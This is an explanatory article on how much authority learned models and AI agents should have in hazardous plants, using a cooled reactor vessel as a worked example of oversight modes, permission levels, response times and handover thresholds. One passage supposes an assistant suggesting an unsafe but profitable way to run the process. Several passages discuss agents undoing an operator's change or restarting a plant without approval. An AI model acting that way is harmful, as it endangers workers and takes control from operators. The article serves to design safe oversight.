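# When automated machine-learning decisions in hazardous plants should give way to human judgement

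## How an automated plant is controlled and where learned models fit

Refineries, chemical works, power stations and water plants run under automatic control. Instruments report temperatures, pressures and flows to computers, the computers adjust valves and pumps, and a small crew in a control room deals with whatever the automation cannot handle. Engineers call this equipment operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from office computing. It increasingly includes learned models, which are programs fitted to data rather than written out rule by rule. Some of these models only advise the crew, while others adjust the plant directly. Using them means settling which decisions still need a person. A less obvious difficulty is that people alter pipes, valves and materials, and a model whose data do not show the alteration keeps calculating as if the plant had not changed.

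### From the valve to the control room

The basic unit of plant control is the control loop. For example, a vessel in which a reaction gives off heat may be cooled by water running through a jacket around it. A sensor measures the vessel's temperature. A controller, which is a small dedicated computer, compares the reading with a target called the setpoint and sends a command to an actuator, here a motorised valve on the water line. In this arrangement, called feedback control, the controller opens the valve further if the vessel runs warm and eases off as the temperature falls. The standard rule inside the controller, PID (proportional, integral, derivative), corrects according to the size of the present error, the error that has built up so far and how fast the error is changing. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes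 closed loops of this kind from open loops, in which established settings fix the output, and from manual mode, in which people control everything.

One control loop can direct another. The temperature controller can pass a desired water flow to a second, faster controller, which moves the valve until the flow meter shows that figure. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, and people cannot act that fast or that regularly, hour after hour. A supervisory computer sends setpoints to the local loops and collects readings. On a single site this is usually a distributed control system; pipelines, grids and other scattered equipment use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Some plants add model predictive control, in which software uses a mathematical model of the process to plan several moves ahead, and real-time optimisation, which recalculates the most profitable setpoints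 as conditions change.

Operators see all this on screens in the control room. They can change a setpoint, switch a loop to manual, or send someone outside to turn a wheel. An alarm means that a reading has left its normal range and someone has to respond in time. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warns in its guidance on control systems that alarms should not arrive faster than an operator can act on them, since a severe upset can set off a flood of them. The readings also go into a database called the historian. Many of a plant's learned models are trained on this data, so they cannot learn about a change that the historian never records.

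### The safety instrumented system

HSE observes that plants install ordinary process control mainly for economic reasons. Separate equipment protects against serious accidents. A safety instrumented system typically has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit. On the vessel, it might cut off the feed of reactants if the temperature gets too high, an action engineers call a trip. For a long time, designers kept these systems physically and logically separate from ordinary control so that a control failure would leave the protection intact. NIST notes that some newer designs let the two exchange data, though the safety system must still meet its own standard, IEC 61511.

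The safety integrity level, or SIL, grades how reliably a safety function must work. For functions that act only occasionally, it is based on the probability that they fail when needed. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of training slides from an industry group, puts SIL 1 at a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4 at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

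Much of the arithmetic concerns faults that stay hidden until someone runs a test. If a device develops such faults at a rate λ per hour and technicians test it every T hours, a fault has on average been present for half the interval, so the probability of failure is roughly λT/2. For a shut-off valve with a λ of 2.1 per million hours and yearly tests, the slides calculate a probability of about 0.009, or 1 in 110. Adding a second valve in the same line lowers it to about 1 in 950. The reduction would be larger, but the slides assume that one fault in ten disables both valves. The complete function, with three pressure sensors and redundant logic, reduces the risk by a factor of 777. Assuming instead that tests miss some faults, and making a few smaller corrections, cuts the factor for the same hardware by more than half, to 295. Both figures lie within SIL 2.

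HSE also gives figures for people and ordinary software on this scale. Where safety depends on an operator taking the correct action, it assumes the operator will fail about one time in ten, or one in a hundred if the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, which is SIL 1 at best. For an ordinary control system, a plant may claim no better than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about eleven years). The risk assessment has to count such a failure among the causes of an accident, and it can't count the control system as a protection. A learned model that adjusts a valve should surely be treated the same way, so the trip has to work without it, however accurate the model is.

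*OperAItor* (2026), which proposes a framework of AI agents for running chemical processes through faults, points out that ordinary control regulates normal operation and the safety system guards against specified hazards, but neither necessarily determines the best corrective action after a fault. According to Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, control-room operators still handle most abnormal situations once a disturbance has pushed the process outside the assumptions of the automatic layers.

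### What learned models do at each layer

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, includes a table of AI uses by layer. It places predictive models mostly in the operational layers, from the field devices up to the site-wide supervisory systems, and language models mostly in the business networks above, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

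The most established use of learned models is the soft sensor, which estimates a quantity that is hard to measure from quantities that are easy to measure. Typically it estimates product quality, which a laboratory may analyse only once per eight-hour shift or once a day, using temperatures and flows that are measured continuously. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) describes how a soft sensor enters service. Engineers fit the model to past data, check it against data they held back, then run it live for a while and compare its estimates with the laboratory's results. If the estimates remain reasonable, they make the model the measuring device in a control loop. This last step is easy to overlook because the model itself does not change, but the estimates that people used to read now control a valve. It is hard to say how often plants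 get that far. Of the 534 publications on data-driven soft sensors that the paper classifies, 414 used industrial data and only 13 reported industrial use, though companies have little reason to publish what works.

Models for early fault warning detect small deviations that precede a breakdown. CISA's table places simple versions in local controllers and larger ones at the supervisory level, where they alert operators. Maintenance prediction models work over weeks, using historian data, and suggest inspecting or replacing a part. An error means a good part is replaced or a bad one is missed, but it does not directly change anything in the process.

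Learned models act closer to the equipment when they are used for optimisation or direct control. An optimising model picks setpoints, say to save energy or make more product, and the control loops below it work to reach them. In direct control, the learned model does the controller's job. The most studied method for this is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its control rule by trial and reward. As of January 2024, Lawrence and colleagues found its use on physical systems "sparse", with tests mostly on small tank rigs. In one cautious variant, the learning program retunes a PID controller, which still moves the valve by its usual rule. In its guidance, HSE describes any learning system in direct process control as novel and asks for an adequate assessment of its risks, but the guidance is so old that it lists parts of IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard, as drafts.

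Language models have recently spread from business networks to systems closer to the plant controls. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, report on an assistant at two gas-fired plants that helps engineers trace which programmed conditions could have caused a trip. It has read-only access, and fixed software retrieves the evidence for the language model to explain. Assistants that recommend actions carry more risk. Tan and Hoffmann (2026), in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, give the example of an operator who asks how to run the process in a condition that looks more profitable but is unsafe. The assistant might well suggest a way, based on its general knowledge of similar plants.

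Some researchers want language models to handle the situations that automatic control now leaves to operators. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the model proposes recovery actions and a separate program must check each one before it is carried out. Alhazmi tested a similar design on a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. The language model could change nine setpoints, switch on control loops that engineers had prepared, start one of four approved procedures or order a shutdown, but it could not control valves directly. Software checked each proposal against fixed limits and, for setpoint and loop changes, simulated the next six hours. The models stabilised almost every disturbance that had shut the plant down under reduced control, but they also intervened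 in upsets that would have settled by themselves. As Alhazmi says, these results are an upper bound, because the simulation used for screening had the exact state of the plant and the disturbance acting on it, which is information no real plant has.

### Advice, action and the person's part

Whatever its task, a learned model runs in one of two modes, and its code can be the same in both. In advisory mode, it recommends an action and a person carries it out. In closed-loop mode, its output changes the plant without a person acting first. Control engineers also call any feedback controller "closed loop", but here the term means only that no person acts between the model and the equipment.

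Closed-loop mode does not specify what people do while the model runs. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, define four modes of oversight for critical infrastructure. The table applies them to the vessel's cooling water. The third row is a halfway case, in which the system carries out the action only after a person agrees.

| Oversight mode | The person's part | Cooling water on the vessel |
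|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | None in routine running; designers fix the limits and the fallback beforehand | The model changes the flow and nobody follows the individual moves |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt or take over | The model changes the flow; the operator can switch the loop to manual |
| Human in the loop | Must approve before the action proceeds | The model proposes a flow; the valve stays where it is until the operator accepts |
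| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and the rules for escalation | Plant staff decide which flows the model may choose and when it must stop |

Sharma and Pursiainen regard the line between "on" and "in" as the crucial one. If the operator is busy and does nothing, the action goes ahead when a human is on the loop but waits when a human is in the loop. Waiting can itself be a hazard, for example when a vessel is heating up and a request for more water goes unanswered. The modes can also be combined, with a plant manager in command of a model's limits while an operator on the loop watches it. Sharma and Pursiainen expect systems to switch between modes as conditions change.

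### The cooled vessel in numbers

The vessel will serve as an example throughout, so it needs figures. They are illustrative and describe no real plant. The reaction produces 1,000 kW of heat. The cooling water may warm by 10 K on its way through the jacket, and a kilogram of water takes up about 4.18 kJ for each kelvin, so carrying off all the heat requires

1,000 ÷ (4.18 × 10) ≈ 23.9 kg of water per second.

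The vessel's contents absorb 25,000 kJ for each kelvin they warm. If the water stopped altogether while the reaction continued, the temperature would rise by 1,000 ÷ 25,000 = 0.04 K per second. An automatic trip is set 12 K above the normal temperature, so it would act after 300 seconds, or five minutes. The trip is part of the safety instrumented system and receives no input from the learned model.

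The learned model sets the water flow using the temperatures and the reading from a flow meter on the water line. A short bypass pipe with a hand-operated valve runs around the meter so that the crew can keep water running while they service it. Water in the bypass still reaches the jacket, but the meter does not count it, and no sensor reports whether the valve is open. For heat-producing reactions, HSE advises measuring the flow of cooling water directly, because knowing that the pump is running is not enough. The vessel follows that advice, but the measurement can still be wrong if someone opens the bypass valve.

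Tan and Hoffmann, who work at the automation company ABB, say that owners overhaul their plants every couple of years without updating the engineering data. They give this as one reason to fit models to measurements rather than build them from physics. But an overhaul also causes a problem for a fitted model already in service, because its training data describe the plant as it was before the overhaul. Which decisions about the cooling water should the model make, and when should its authority end?

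## Which decisions need a person: harm, reversibility and time

Engineers should sort a model's decisions before they switch it on. It makes sense to sort them action by action, because one model can take both harmless and dangerous actions. On the cooled vessel, the model might raise or lower the water flow, cut off the feed of reactants, or restart the feed after a trip. A plant could reasonably let the model raise the water flow on its own but require permission to restart the feed.

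Whether a decision needs a person depends mainly on four factors: the worst credible harm, whether people can undo the action, how much time there is, and whether an independent safety system would catch an error. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes much the same list for AI that writes, defends and tests software, and adds whether an attacker could influence the model's inputs. Ghanem cautions that physical systems need separate treatment because what happens in them is often irreversible.

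### The worst credible harm

Plants usually have much of this information already, in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the equipment and asks what would follow if a flow, level, pressure or temperature went too high or too low. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reproduces part of a HAZOP for a group of storage spheres. (An IPL is an independent protection layer, a safeguard that works even if the others fail.) The spheres can take 1.95 MPa, and the column that feeds them normally runs at 1.75 MPa, so the team judged overpressure from overfilling not credible unless every sphere filled up and the liquid then expanded with heat. Otherwise, some pumps would trip and production would be lost. A model that chose which sphere to fill could probably have a good deal of freedom,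 as long as something else kept the spheres from all being full at once.

Lowering the flow of cooling water to the vessel is clearly the more dangerous action, since the contents may overheat and the reaction may run away. Raising the flow is usually safe, but too much cooling can slow the reaction until unreacted material builds up, and that material may react all at once when the vessel warms again. The analysis therefore has to cover the later effects of each action as well as the immediate ones.

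Keeping a model in advisory mode reduces but does not eliminate the harm it can do. *The Missing Variable* (2025) examines a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen, in which the AI only supports control-room operators and a separate emergency shutdown serves as a backup. Even there, a monitoring tool that gives poor explanations or makes the task more complex can leave operators less able to decide well.

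### Whether people can undo the action

Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion, because it "converts an error into a cost". In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) contrast an agent that commits changes to a code repository, where anyone can restore the old version, with one that sends control commands to a chemical process, which they class as irreversible.

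That seems too sweeping for a single valve movement. An operator can reopen the vessel's water valve in seconds, but the contents will still hold the heat they absorbed while it was closed. Suppose they have warmed by 3 K. Running the water 10% above its normal flow removes an extra 100 kW, which cools the vessel by 0.24 K a minute, so it takes about 12 minutes to return to normal. If the reaction speeds up until it produces more heat than full cooling can remove, no valve position will bring it back under control. Operators can reverse many plant actions only for a limited time, and how long they have depends on the third factor.

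### The time available

The process safety time is the time between a fault that could cause harm and the harm itself, if nobody and nothing intervenes. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it by dividing the distance to danger by the speed of approach:

process safety time = (hazardous value − alarm value) ÷ rate of change.

Their formula starts the clock at the alarm, whereas the definition in IEC 61511 starts it at the failure, so anyone comparing two figures has to check where each begins. Either way, a plant can leave the response to a person only if

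detection + diagnosis + decision + action + plant response < process safety time.

The last term on the left is easy to forget. After someone opens a valve, the water still has to reach the jacket and cool the vessel.

If the model sets the vessel's water flow 6 kg per second too low, the water carries away 6 × 4.18 × 10 ≈ 251 kW less heat. That heat warms the contents by 251 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 0.010 K per second, or 0.60 K a minute, and the temperature reaches the trip, 12 K above normal, in about 20 minutes. An alarm set at 3 K above normal would sound after five minutes, leaving 15 minutes before the trip. The operator may well have time to notice the low flow and correct it.

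The trip acts before any harm occurs, so those 20 minutes are shorter than the full process safety time. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) gives process safety time as the sum of the time to the trip and the time then available for the safety function to act. The trip is still the sensible deadline for the operator, because the safety system has taken over after that point.

The calculation assumes that the reaction produces heat at a constant rate and that the water always warms by 10 K. Water that flows more slowly spends longer in the jacket and warms by more than that, so the real shortfall would be somewhat smaller. Assuming a constant heat rate is more dangerous, because most reactions speed up as they warm. If each kelvin added 50 kW, or 5% of the normal heat, the vessel would reach the trip in about 10 minutes instead of 20. Akintoye and Harrow check their estimates against a dynamic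 simulation because of simplifications like these.

A fault that reached the trip in 90 seconds would need automatic protection, because an operator would hardly have time to find out which alarm came first. Loss of cooling cannot act that fast on this vessel, which takes five minutes to reach the trip even if cooling stops completely. A surge in the reaction could reach it in 90 seconds if it produced about 3,300 kW more heat than the water removed.

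Diagnosis is often the step that goes wrong. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous systems, describes the 2014 release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, that killed four workers at DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas. High-pressure alarms had sounded in the control room, but the crew attributed them to a long-standing problem with what they thought was mostly water in the vent pipes. Liquid methyl mercaptan was actually causing the pressure. The crew had detected the fault, but extra minutes would have helped only if something had made them doubt the familiar explanation.

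### How much time standards give the operator

Several industries have set minimum times, compared in the table, so that designers do not have to argue each case separately. EEMUA 191 is a widely used guide to alarm systems, WENRA is the association of western European nuclear regulators, and the IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets out ONR's own rule and quotes those of WENRA and the IAEA.

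| Guidance | Where it applies | Minimum time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA 191, as Akintoye and Harrow cite it | Alarms that count as a safety layer in process plants | 20 to 30 minutes |
| Bridges and colleagues | Operator responses that count as a safety layer in process plants | More than 5 minutes from the control room, more than 10 out in the plant, and preferably at most half the process safety time |
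| ONR | British nuclear sites | About 30 minutes |
| WENRA | Existing power reactors | 30 minutes, with exceptions only if justified |
| IAEA | Safety analysis of nuclear plants | For example, 30 minutes in the control room and 60 in the field |

ONR admits that its 30-minute figure does not come from a systematic study of how long operators need. It reasons that people are most likely to err just after an event begins, when they face stress and a mass of indications, so the engineered systems should be able to manage alone for a while. ONR measures the time from when the plant signals the demand to the operator, whereas WENRA measures it from the start of the event. When the control room directs an action out in the plant, ONR wants the full 30 minutes allowed for diagnosis, plus time for communication, travel and turning the valve.

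Some tasks justify allowing less than 30 minutes. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already engaged in the work, can immediately recognise the few possible faults, and can respond to all of them by stopping. ONR also accepts that the operators of simpler nuclear facilities may argue that 30 minutes has little value for them. Regulators still look closely at short times. In 1997 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reviewed a reactor modification that assumed operators had 11.3 minutes to switch over the emergency cooling after a small pipe break, and determined that the change raised a safety question nobody had yet reviewed.

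The vessel's operator has 15 minutes from the alarm, which falls short of EEMUA's figure. Bridges and colleagues would allow half of that time, 7.5 minutes, for the response, which is enough to make a correction from the control room but not to send someone outside. Below 15 minutes, they no longer accept expert judgement alone as proof that the response works, and ask for a calculation or drill records. Akintoye and Harrow found the same problem in a real design. When they simulated three faults on a column in a para-xylene plant, the process safety time was well below 20 minutes in each case, so an alarm could not count as protection.

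This means that the plant's safety case cannot rely on the operator to correct the flow in time. The operator should still try to correct it rather than wait for the trip, because a timely correction avoids a shutdown.

### Whether an independent system would catch the error

The vessel's automatic trip backs up both the model and the operator, so if the model sends too little water to the jacket, the likely result is lost production. This is a strong argument for letting the model adjust the flow at all, but the argument has two limits.

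Every error that reaches the protective trip relies on it to work, and trips sometimes fail. If a trip fails once in 100 demands and has to act once in ten years, the vessel overheats unprotected about once in 1,000 years. If a model's errors trigger the trip every year, that rises to about once in 100 years, even though the trip itself has not changed.

The other limit is that the safeguard must be independent. Bridges and colleagues require that no single failure can disable two layers, including a failure in the valves and thin pipes that connect an instrument to the process or in any bypass around it. They give no credit for an operator correcting his or her own error, or for an alarm that appears through the control system if that system is already counted as a layer. An operator who reads the same flow meter as the model is therefore not an independent check on that reading. HSE's *Operator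 Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* adds that if an alarm and the response to it are claimed to cut the risk by more than a factor of ten, the whole arrangement, including the person, counts as a safety instrumented system.

Attackers can reach the safety layer too. Perez describes Triton, malware built to reprogram safety controllers. Investigators found it in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, and did so only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

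### From the four factors to a level of permission

Sharma and Pursiainen match their four oversight modes to kinds of task. They would fully automate routine operation and near-instant stabilisation, such as balancing an electricity grid's load within milliseconds, provided that the design and its safeguards assure safety. For predictive maintenance and steady running, they would put a human on the loop, who can take over if the AI misreads a physical anomaly. Restoring or reconfiguring a service needs a human in the loop, because an error may do major harm. In a crisis, people take command, because the trade-offs involve political and ethical responsibility.

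They derived this from literature and standards and did not test it on a plant. It works reasonably well as a first way to sort tasks. Under it, the model adjusts the vessel's water during steady running while an operator watches, and a restart after a trip waits for approval. But a task can change category halfway through if a fault begins during steady running, and a person or a system has to notice the change. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) divides the work by speed instead. In its design for a mine's remote control centre, conventional controllers keep everything on the scale of milliseconds, AI agents work over minutes, and a person must validate any destructive action before it goes ahead.

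As agents improve, it becomes tempting to let them do whatever they can do. Zheng and colleagues try to prevent this by grading the two things separately. Capability runs from C1, a model that recognises patterns when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. Permission runs from A1 to A5:

- At A1, the agent performs a single bounded task when a person calls it.
- At A2, it only advises.
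- At A3, it acts under supervision, and each action must have approval, be reversible or come with a way to limit the damage.
- At A4, people set the goals and constraints and no longer supervise the steps.
- At A5, they set only the policies.

Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which sets the highest level of permission it can have. They then lower that level until the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the company does not deploy the system. One of the two deployed examples helps oil-field engineers, who have about 20,000 free-text field reports to review each year. The system is capable of C3, which would permit A3, but the company holds it at A2 because its answers need engineering judgement and nobody can undo a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well. The scheme's weak point is deciding whether a risk is acceptable, for which Zheng and colleagues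 rely on their company's existing risk questionnaires. Harm, reversibility, time and independent protection at least give reviewers specific factors to consider in that decision.

A level such as A3 is too coarse for software to enforce, so designers of plant agents write out the permitted commands. *OperAItor* allows at most three supervisory commands in a plan, such as starting a standby pump. Its agent cannot retune controllers, change protection thresholds or bypass the safety system. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent on an industrial air-drying plant whose setpoint changes all pass through fixed code. The code checks that the setpoint is on the list for that run, that the value is within range, and that no person has recently written to the plant. It then limits the size of each step and the total change per hour, and enforces a waiting time between changes. The check for recent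 human changes is sensible because it keeps the agent from undoing what an operator has just done.

Approval also needs a definite scope. In *LAP* (2026), a protocol that lets agents run laboratory instruments, a human approval covers one action with exact parameters, and the instrument accepts it only once. Under the same rule, an operator who approved a flow of 22 kg per second on the vessel would not have approved 18, or 22 again the next day.

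### May an agent stop what it may not restart?

Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), who work for a software vendor, give an example of unequal permissions in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*. The example illustrates their policy language and does not come from a running terminal. An agent monitors the transfer of liquefied natural gas. If a sensor has detected a gas leak and the system has validated the sensor, the agent may stop the transfer at once, raise an alarm and notify the control room. If the agent later asks to restart the transfer, the software suspends the request until the control-room supervisor approves it. A rejection is final, and if nobody answers, the request lapses or stays on hold.

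These factors explain the asymmetry between stopping and restarting. A needless stop loses some hours of transfer, but the terminal can resume. A mistaken restart may pump liquefied gas through a leak. A leak also gets worse by the minute, while a stopped transfer can usually wait for a supervisor. Similarly, ONR says operators may start a safety function early, but the design should prevent them from cancelling a correct one.

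As written, the rule would give the agent no authority to stop anything during a real leak if the system could not validate the sensor, because the software refuses any action that no policy allows. The terminal would need a conventional gas-detection shutdown in any case.

A harder objection is that stopping is not always safe. Perez explains that a refinery or reactor holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in mid-reaction, and that closing a valve or cutting the power without regard to that state can cause the runaway or release that the stop was meant to prevent. A process plant therefore has to shut down in a designed order. The effects can also spread to other units. PTQ describes a refinery project where loss of steam could have set off a cascade of safety shutdowns elsewhere in the plant. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026)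 describes a physics laboratory where the usual permissions are reversed. The agent runs experiments on trapped ions by itself, but needs approval to switch off the field that holds them, because doing so loses every ion.

Permission to "stop" is therefore too vague. On the vessel, stopping the feed of reactants removes the source of heat, but stopping the cooling water creates the emergency. The liquefied-gas rule still works if the agent may trigger only a particular shutdown sequence that engineers have already examined for the plant's current state, and cannot compose its own. Perez notes that under Californian refinery rules, any employee may recommend a shutdown on process-safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. An agent that isn't trusted to choose the right sequence could likewise be allowed to recommend a shutdown but not to order one.

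The other half of the asymmetry has stronger support. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a German assessment catalogue, adopts a robot safety standard's rule that a stop has priority over every other function and stays active until someone explicitly confirms a reset. Restarting without such a confirmation is unlikely to be worth the minutes saved in any plant.

### Too fast for a person, too consequential for a model

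These factors sometimes conflict, as when a decision must be made too quickly for a person to review it but an error could kill someone. Requiring approval doesn't help, because the operator would respond too late or approve without reading the request. Under Ghanem's scheme, the plant can either let the machine act within limits that an accountable person set in advance or not automate the decision. Plants also have a third, older option, which is conventional protection.

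Conventional protection should come first, including for the 90-second fault. ONR expects automatic safety systems to handle any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes, where "automatic" means fixed logic that engineers can test. A trip is crude because it stops production whatever the cause, but engineers can calculate how often it will fail. That is very hard to do for a learned model in a situation its training data hardly cover.

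Limits set in advance are more useful for decisions that a trip handles too bluntly. Engineers write down an operating envelope, the range of plant conditions in which the model may act, and fixed software enforces it. On the vessel, they might prevent the model from setting the flow more than 2 kg per second below the 23.9 that the reaction needs. The model could then cause a shortfall of at most about 84 kW, which warms the vessel by 0.2 K a minute, so the vessel takes an hour to reach the trip. This gives a person 60 minutes to respond instead of 20, which is enough even by the stricter standards. The limit works only while the reaction produces 1,000 kW and the meter reads correctly, so engineers need to revise it whenever the plant runs differently.

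If neither method is good enough, the owner can leave the model out of that decision, run the water at a generous fixed flow and pay for the extra pumping. Where operators cannot show that they would act in time, ONR suggests changing the plant or the way it runs. Halving the rate of reaction in the vessel, for example, would leave ten minutes instead of five between a complete loss of cooling and the trip.

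## How a running model hands a decision to a person

Engineers can decide in advance which actions a model may take, but they cannot know which of its outputs will be wrong. The vessel's model is allowed to set the water flow during steady running, and it usually does this well. But if a sensor sticks, or the plant enters a condition that rarely appears in the training data, the model still produces a flow figure. That figure looks like any other, so the plant needs another way to detect when a figure is unreliable.

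On the vessel, a handover might go like this:

1. The model reads the temperatures and the flow meter and proposes a flow of 22.5 kg per second.
2. A test judges the proposal. It may use the model's confidence, how unusual the readings are, or whether the flow lies within the operating envelope.
3. If the proposal passes, the control system applies it. If it fails, fixed software blocks it.
4. The operator gets a message with the proposed flow, the test it failed and what is controlling the valve now.
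5. The plant moves to its fallback, here an ordinary PID loop that controls the vessel's temperature.

The fallback should take over the valve at once, without waiting for the operator to read the message, and the operator then decides what to do next. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) gives online forums as a typical place for handing doubtful cases to people, but the vessel cannot wait for a person the way a forum post can wait in a queue.

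### When asking is worth the cost

Asking a person about every output would be slow and expensive, so the test needs a threshold. Let p be the probability that the model's output is wrong and q the probability that the person would get the same case wrong. An error causes a loss L, and asking costs c, which covers the operator's time and anything the plant loses while it waits. Acting on the output costs pL on average. Asking costs c every time, plus qL for the person's own errors. The model should therefore act only if

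pL < c + qL, which is the same as p < q + c/L.

Suppose a wrong flow costs £50,000 in lost production, asking the operator costs £500, and the operator is wrong 1% of the time. The model should ask only if its own probability of error, p, is above a threshold of 0.01 + 500/50,000 = 2%. If p is 1.5%, the model should act, because the operator's better judgement would save only £250 on average. For an adjustment that could waste at most £2,000 of energy, the threshold rises to 26%, and asking is rarely worthwhile. For very large losses, the cost of asking is negligible by comparison, and the choice depends almost entirely on who is wrong less often.

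Under this rule, the model gets more freedom when the operator is less reliable. If the operator is wrong one time in ten, as HSE usually assumes, the threshold rises to 11%. The arithmetic is right, but the owner would do better to improve the alarms. The value of q must also come from the cases the model finds difficult. These are often difficult for people too, so an operator's average record probably understates q. The rule also averages losses over many decisions, which makes sense for lost production but not for an explosion, so the trip must still protect against explosions.

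Most of the trouble comes from estimating p, the probability that the model is wrong. If the model estimates p at 1% when it is really 6%, it acts at an average cost of £3,000, when asking would have cost £1,000. If it estimates p at 6% when it is really 1%, it asks at a cost of £1,000, when acting would have cost £500 on average. In this example, a needless request wastes at most £1,000, but acting on too low an estimate can waste up to £49,000, so engineers who doubt their estimate of p should err towards asking.

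### Handing over the least certain cases

Selective prediction avoids part of this problem because it only needs to rank cases by confidence, not know the exact value of p. The system passes the least certain cases to a person, a pattern Andersen and Maalej call "Active Moderation". This approach assumes that errors are concentrated among the uncertain cases.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. The system hands the 500 least certain decisions to a person, and these include 60 of the errors. The model keeps 9,500 decisions with 40 errors, so its error rate falls from 1% to 0.42%. Handing over 500 decisions at random would have removed about five errors and left the error rate at about 1%.

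Those 60 errors disappear only if the person corrects them all. If the person misses one in ten, six remain, and a 1% error rate on the 440 outputs that were already right adds about four more. That leaves about 50 wrong decisions out of 10,000, half the original number. The other 40 errors are harder to catch because the model was confident about them. Andersen and Maalej warn that the method cannot catch all misbehaviour and that getting close to perfect takes a great deal of manual work.

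Uncertain cases tend to arrive together, so an operator can be overloaded even when the average workload is light. A model that makes a decision every five minutes takes about 35 days to make 10,000, so 500 handovers come to about 14 a day. A control room with 20 such models would normally get one request every five minutes. If a dip in the power supply disturbs the whole site and makes all 20 models uncertain, the operator gets 20 requests in five minutes. At two minutes each, the operator can answer two or three before the next 20 arrive. The ordinary alarms are sounding at the same time, and overloaded people check less carefully.

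A handover threshold chosen for an average day doesn't protect the operator from too many requests during an upset. It helps if each model drops to its fallback without waiting for an answer, and if the software groups requests by cause, so that the operator sees, for example, one message about a power dip. Designers should also work out how many fallbacks one person can supervise at once, because that number limits how many models the control room can safely run.

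### Whether the stated confidence is right

The threshold rule needs p as a number, and many models supply one. *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (Jourdan, Sen and colleagues, 2021) calls a model's confidence well calibrated when it equals the share of cases the model gets right. Of 1,000 outputs with a confidence of 99%, about 990 should be correct. If only 940 are, the error rate is 6% rather than the 1% implied by the model's confidence, as in the example above. Engineers can measure this gap on data held back from training and correct for it, but the correction assumes that later data will resemble the held-back data.

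Jourdan and colleagues tested several common kinds of model on records from a test rig on which 16 sensors had identified six gases in 13,910 runs over 36 months. The sensors aged and outside conditions changed during that time. The researchers trained the models on half of the first ten months' data, checked them on the other half, and then tested them on the remaining 26 months. They repeated the experiment ten times with different random starting values.

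On the early data, every model was well calibrated. On the later data, all of them became much less accurate and much worse calibrated. Only some became less confident as their accuracy fell. A model that stays confident while its accuracy falls is overconfident, which is the more harmful kind of miscalibration. Random forests, which average the results of many decision trees (100 in this test), deteriorated least. Jourdan and colleagues suggest that each member of such a group fits slightly different quirks of the training data, so the members disagree more when the data change.

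The test was harsh, because nobody retrained the models for over two years, and a plant may drift more slowly than a set of gas sensors. Still, it shows that good calibration when a model enters service doesn't guarantee good calibration a year later, so engineers have to keep comparing the model's confidence with actual results. Where results arrive late, as laboratory analyses do, a steady fall in confidence can at least give an early warning.

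### Error margins and unfamiliar readings

Conformal prediction replaces the model's own confidence with a margin based on its past errors. Suppose the vessel's model also predicts the temperature ten minutes ahead. Engineers take 99 past predictions on data not used in training and sort the errors by size. For a margin that should hold 90% of the time, they use the 90th smallest error, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 0.8 K, every new prediction gets a margin of 0.8 K either way. When the predicted range extends past a temperature limit, the system hands the decision to a person. A classification model gets a set of plausible classes instead of a margin, and the system hands over when the set contains more than one.

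The method works with any model and any error distribution, but the new case must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all 100 could equally well have come in any order. A new feedstock or a fouled heat exchanger breaks that condition.

The 90% is also an average over all cases. Suppose upsets make up 2% of running time. Margins that hold 91% of the time in steady running and only 41% of the time in upsets still give 90% overall. The guarantee would still be true, but it would be of little use during upsets, when the operator most needs it. Engineers can calculate separate margins for upsets if they have data from enough past ones.

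Novelty detection compares the current readings with the training data, without using the model's output. The simplest version checks each sensor against the range it covered in training. Better versions check combinations of readings. For the vessel, the training data may include a coolant flow of 28 kg per second and a temperature 2 K below normal, but not such heavy cooling when the vessel is already cold. If the two occur together, the model has little basis for choosing the next flow.

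Novelty detection relies on the model's errors coinciding with unusual readings, and often they don't. A cold morning can produce unusual but harmless readings, the model can be wrong in familiar conditions, and the detector misses physical changes that leave the readings looking ordinary. Novelty detection is still worth having because it can catch cases where the model is confidently wrong, but passing the test is only weak evidence that the output is right.

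### A combined test on images of steel

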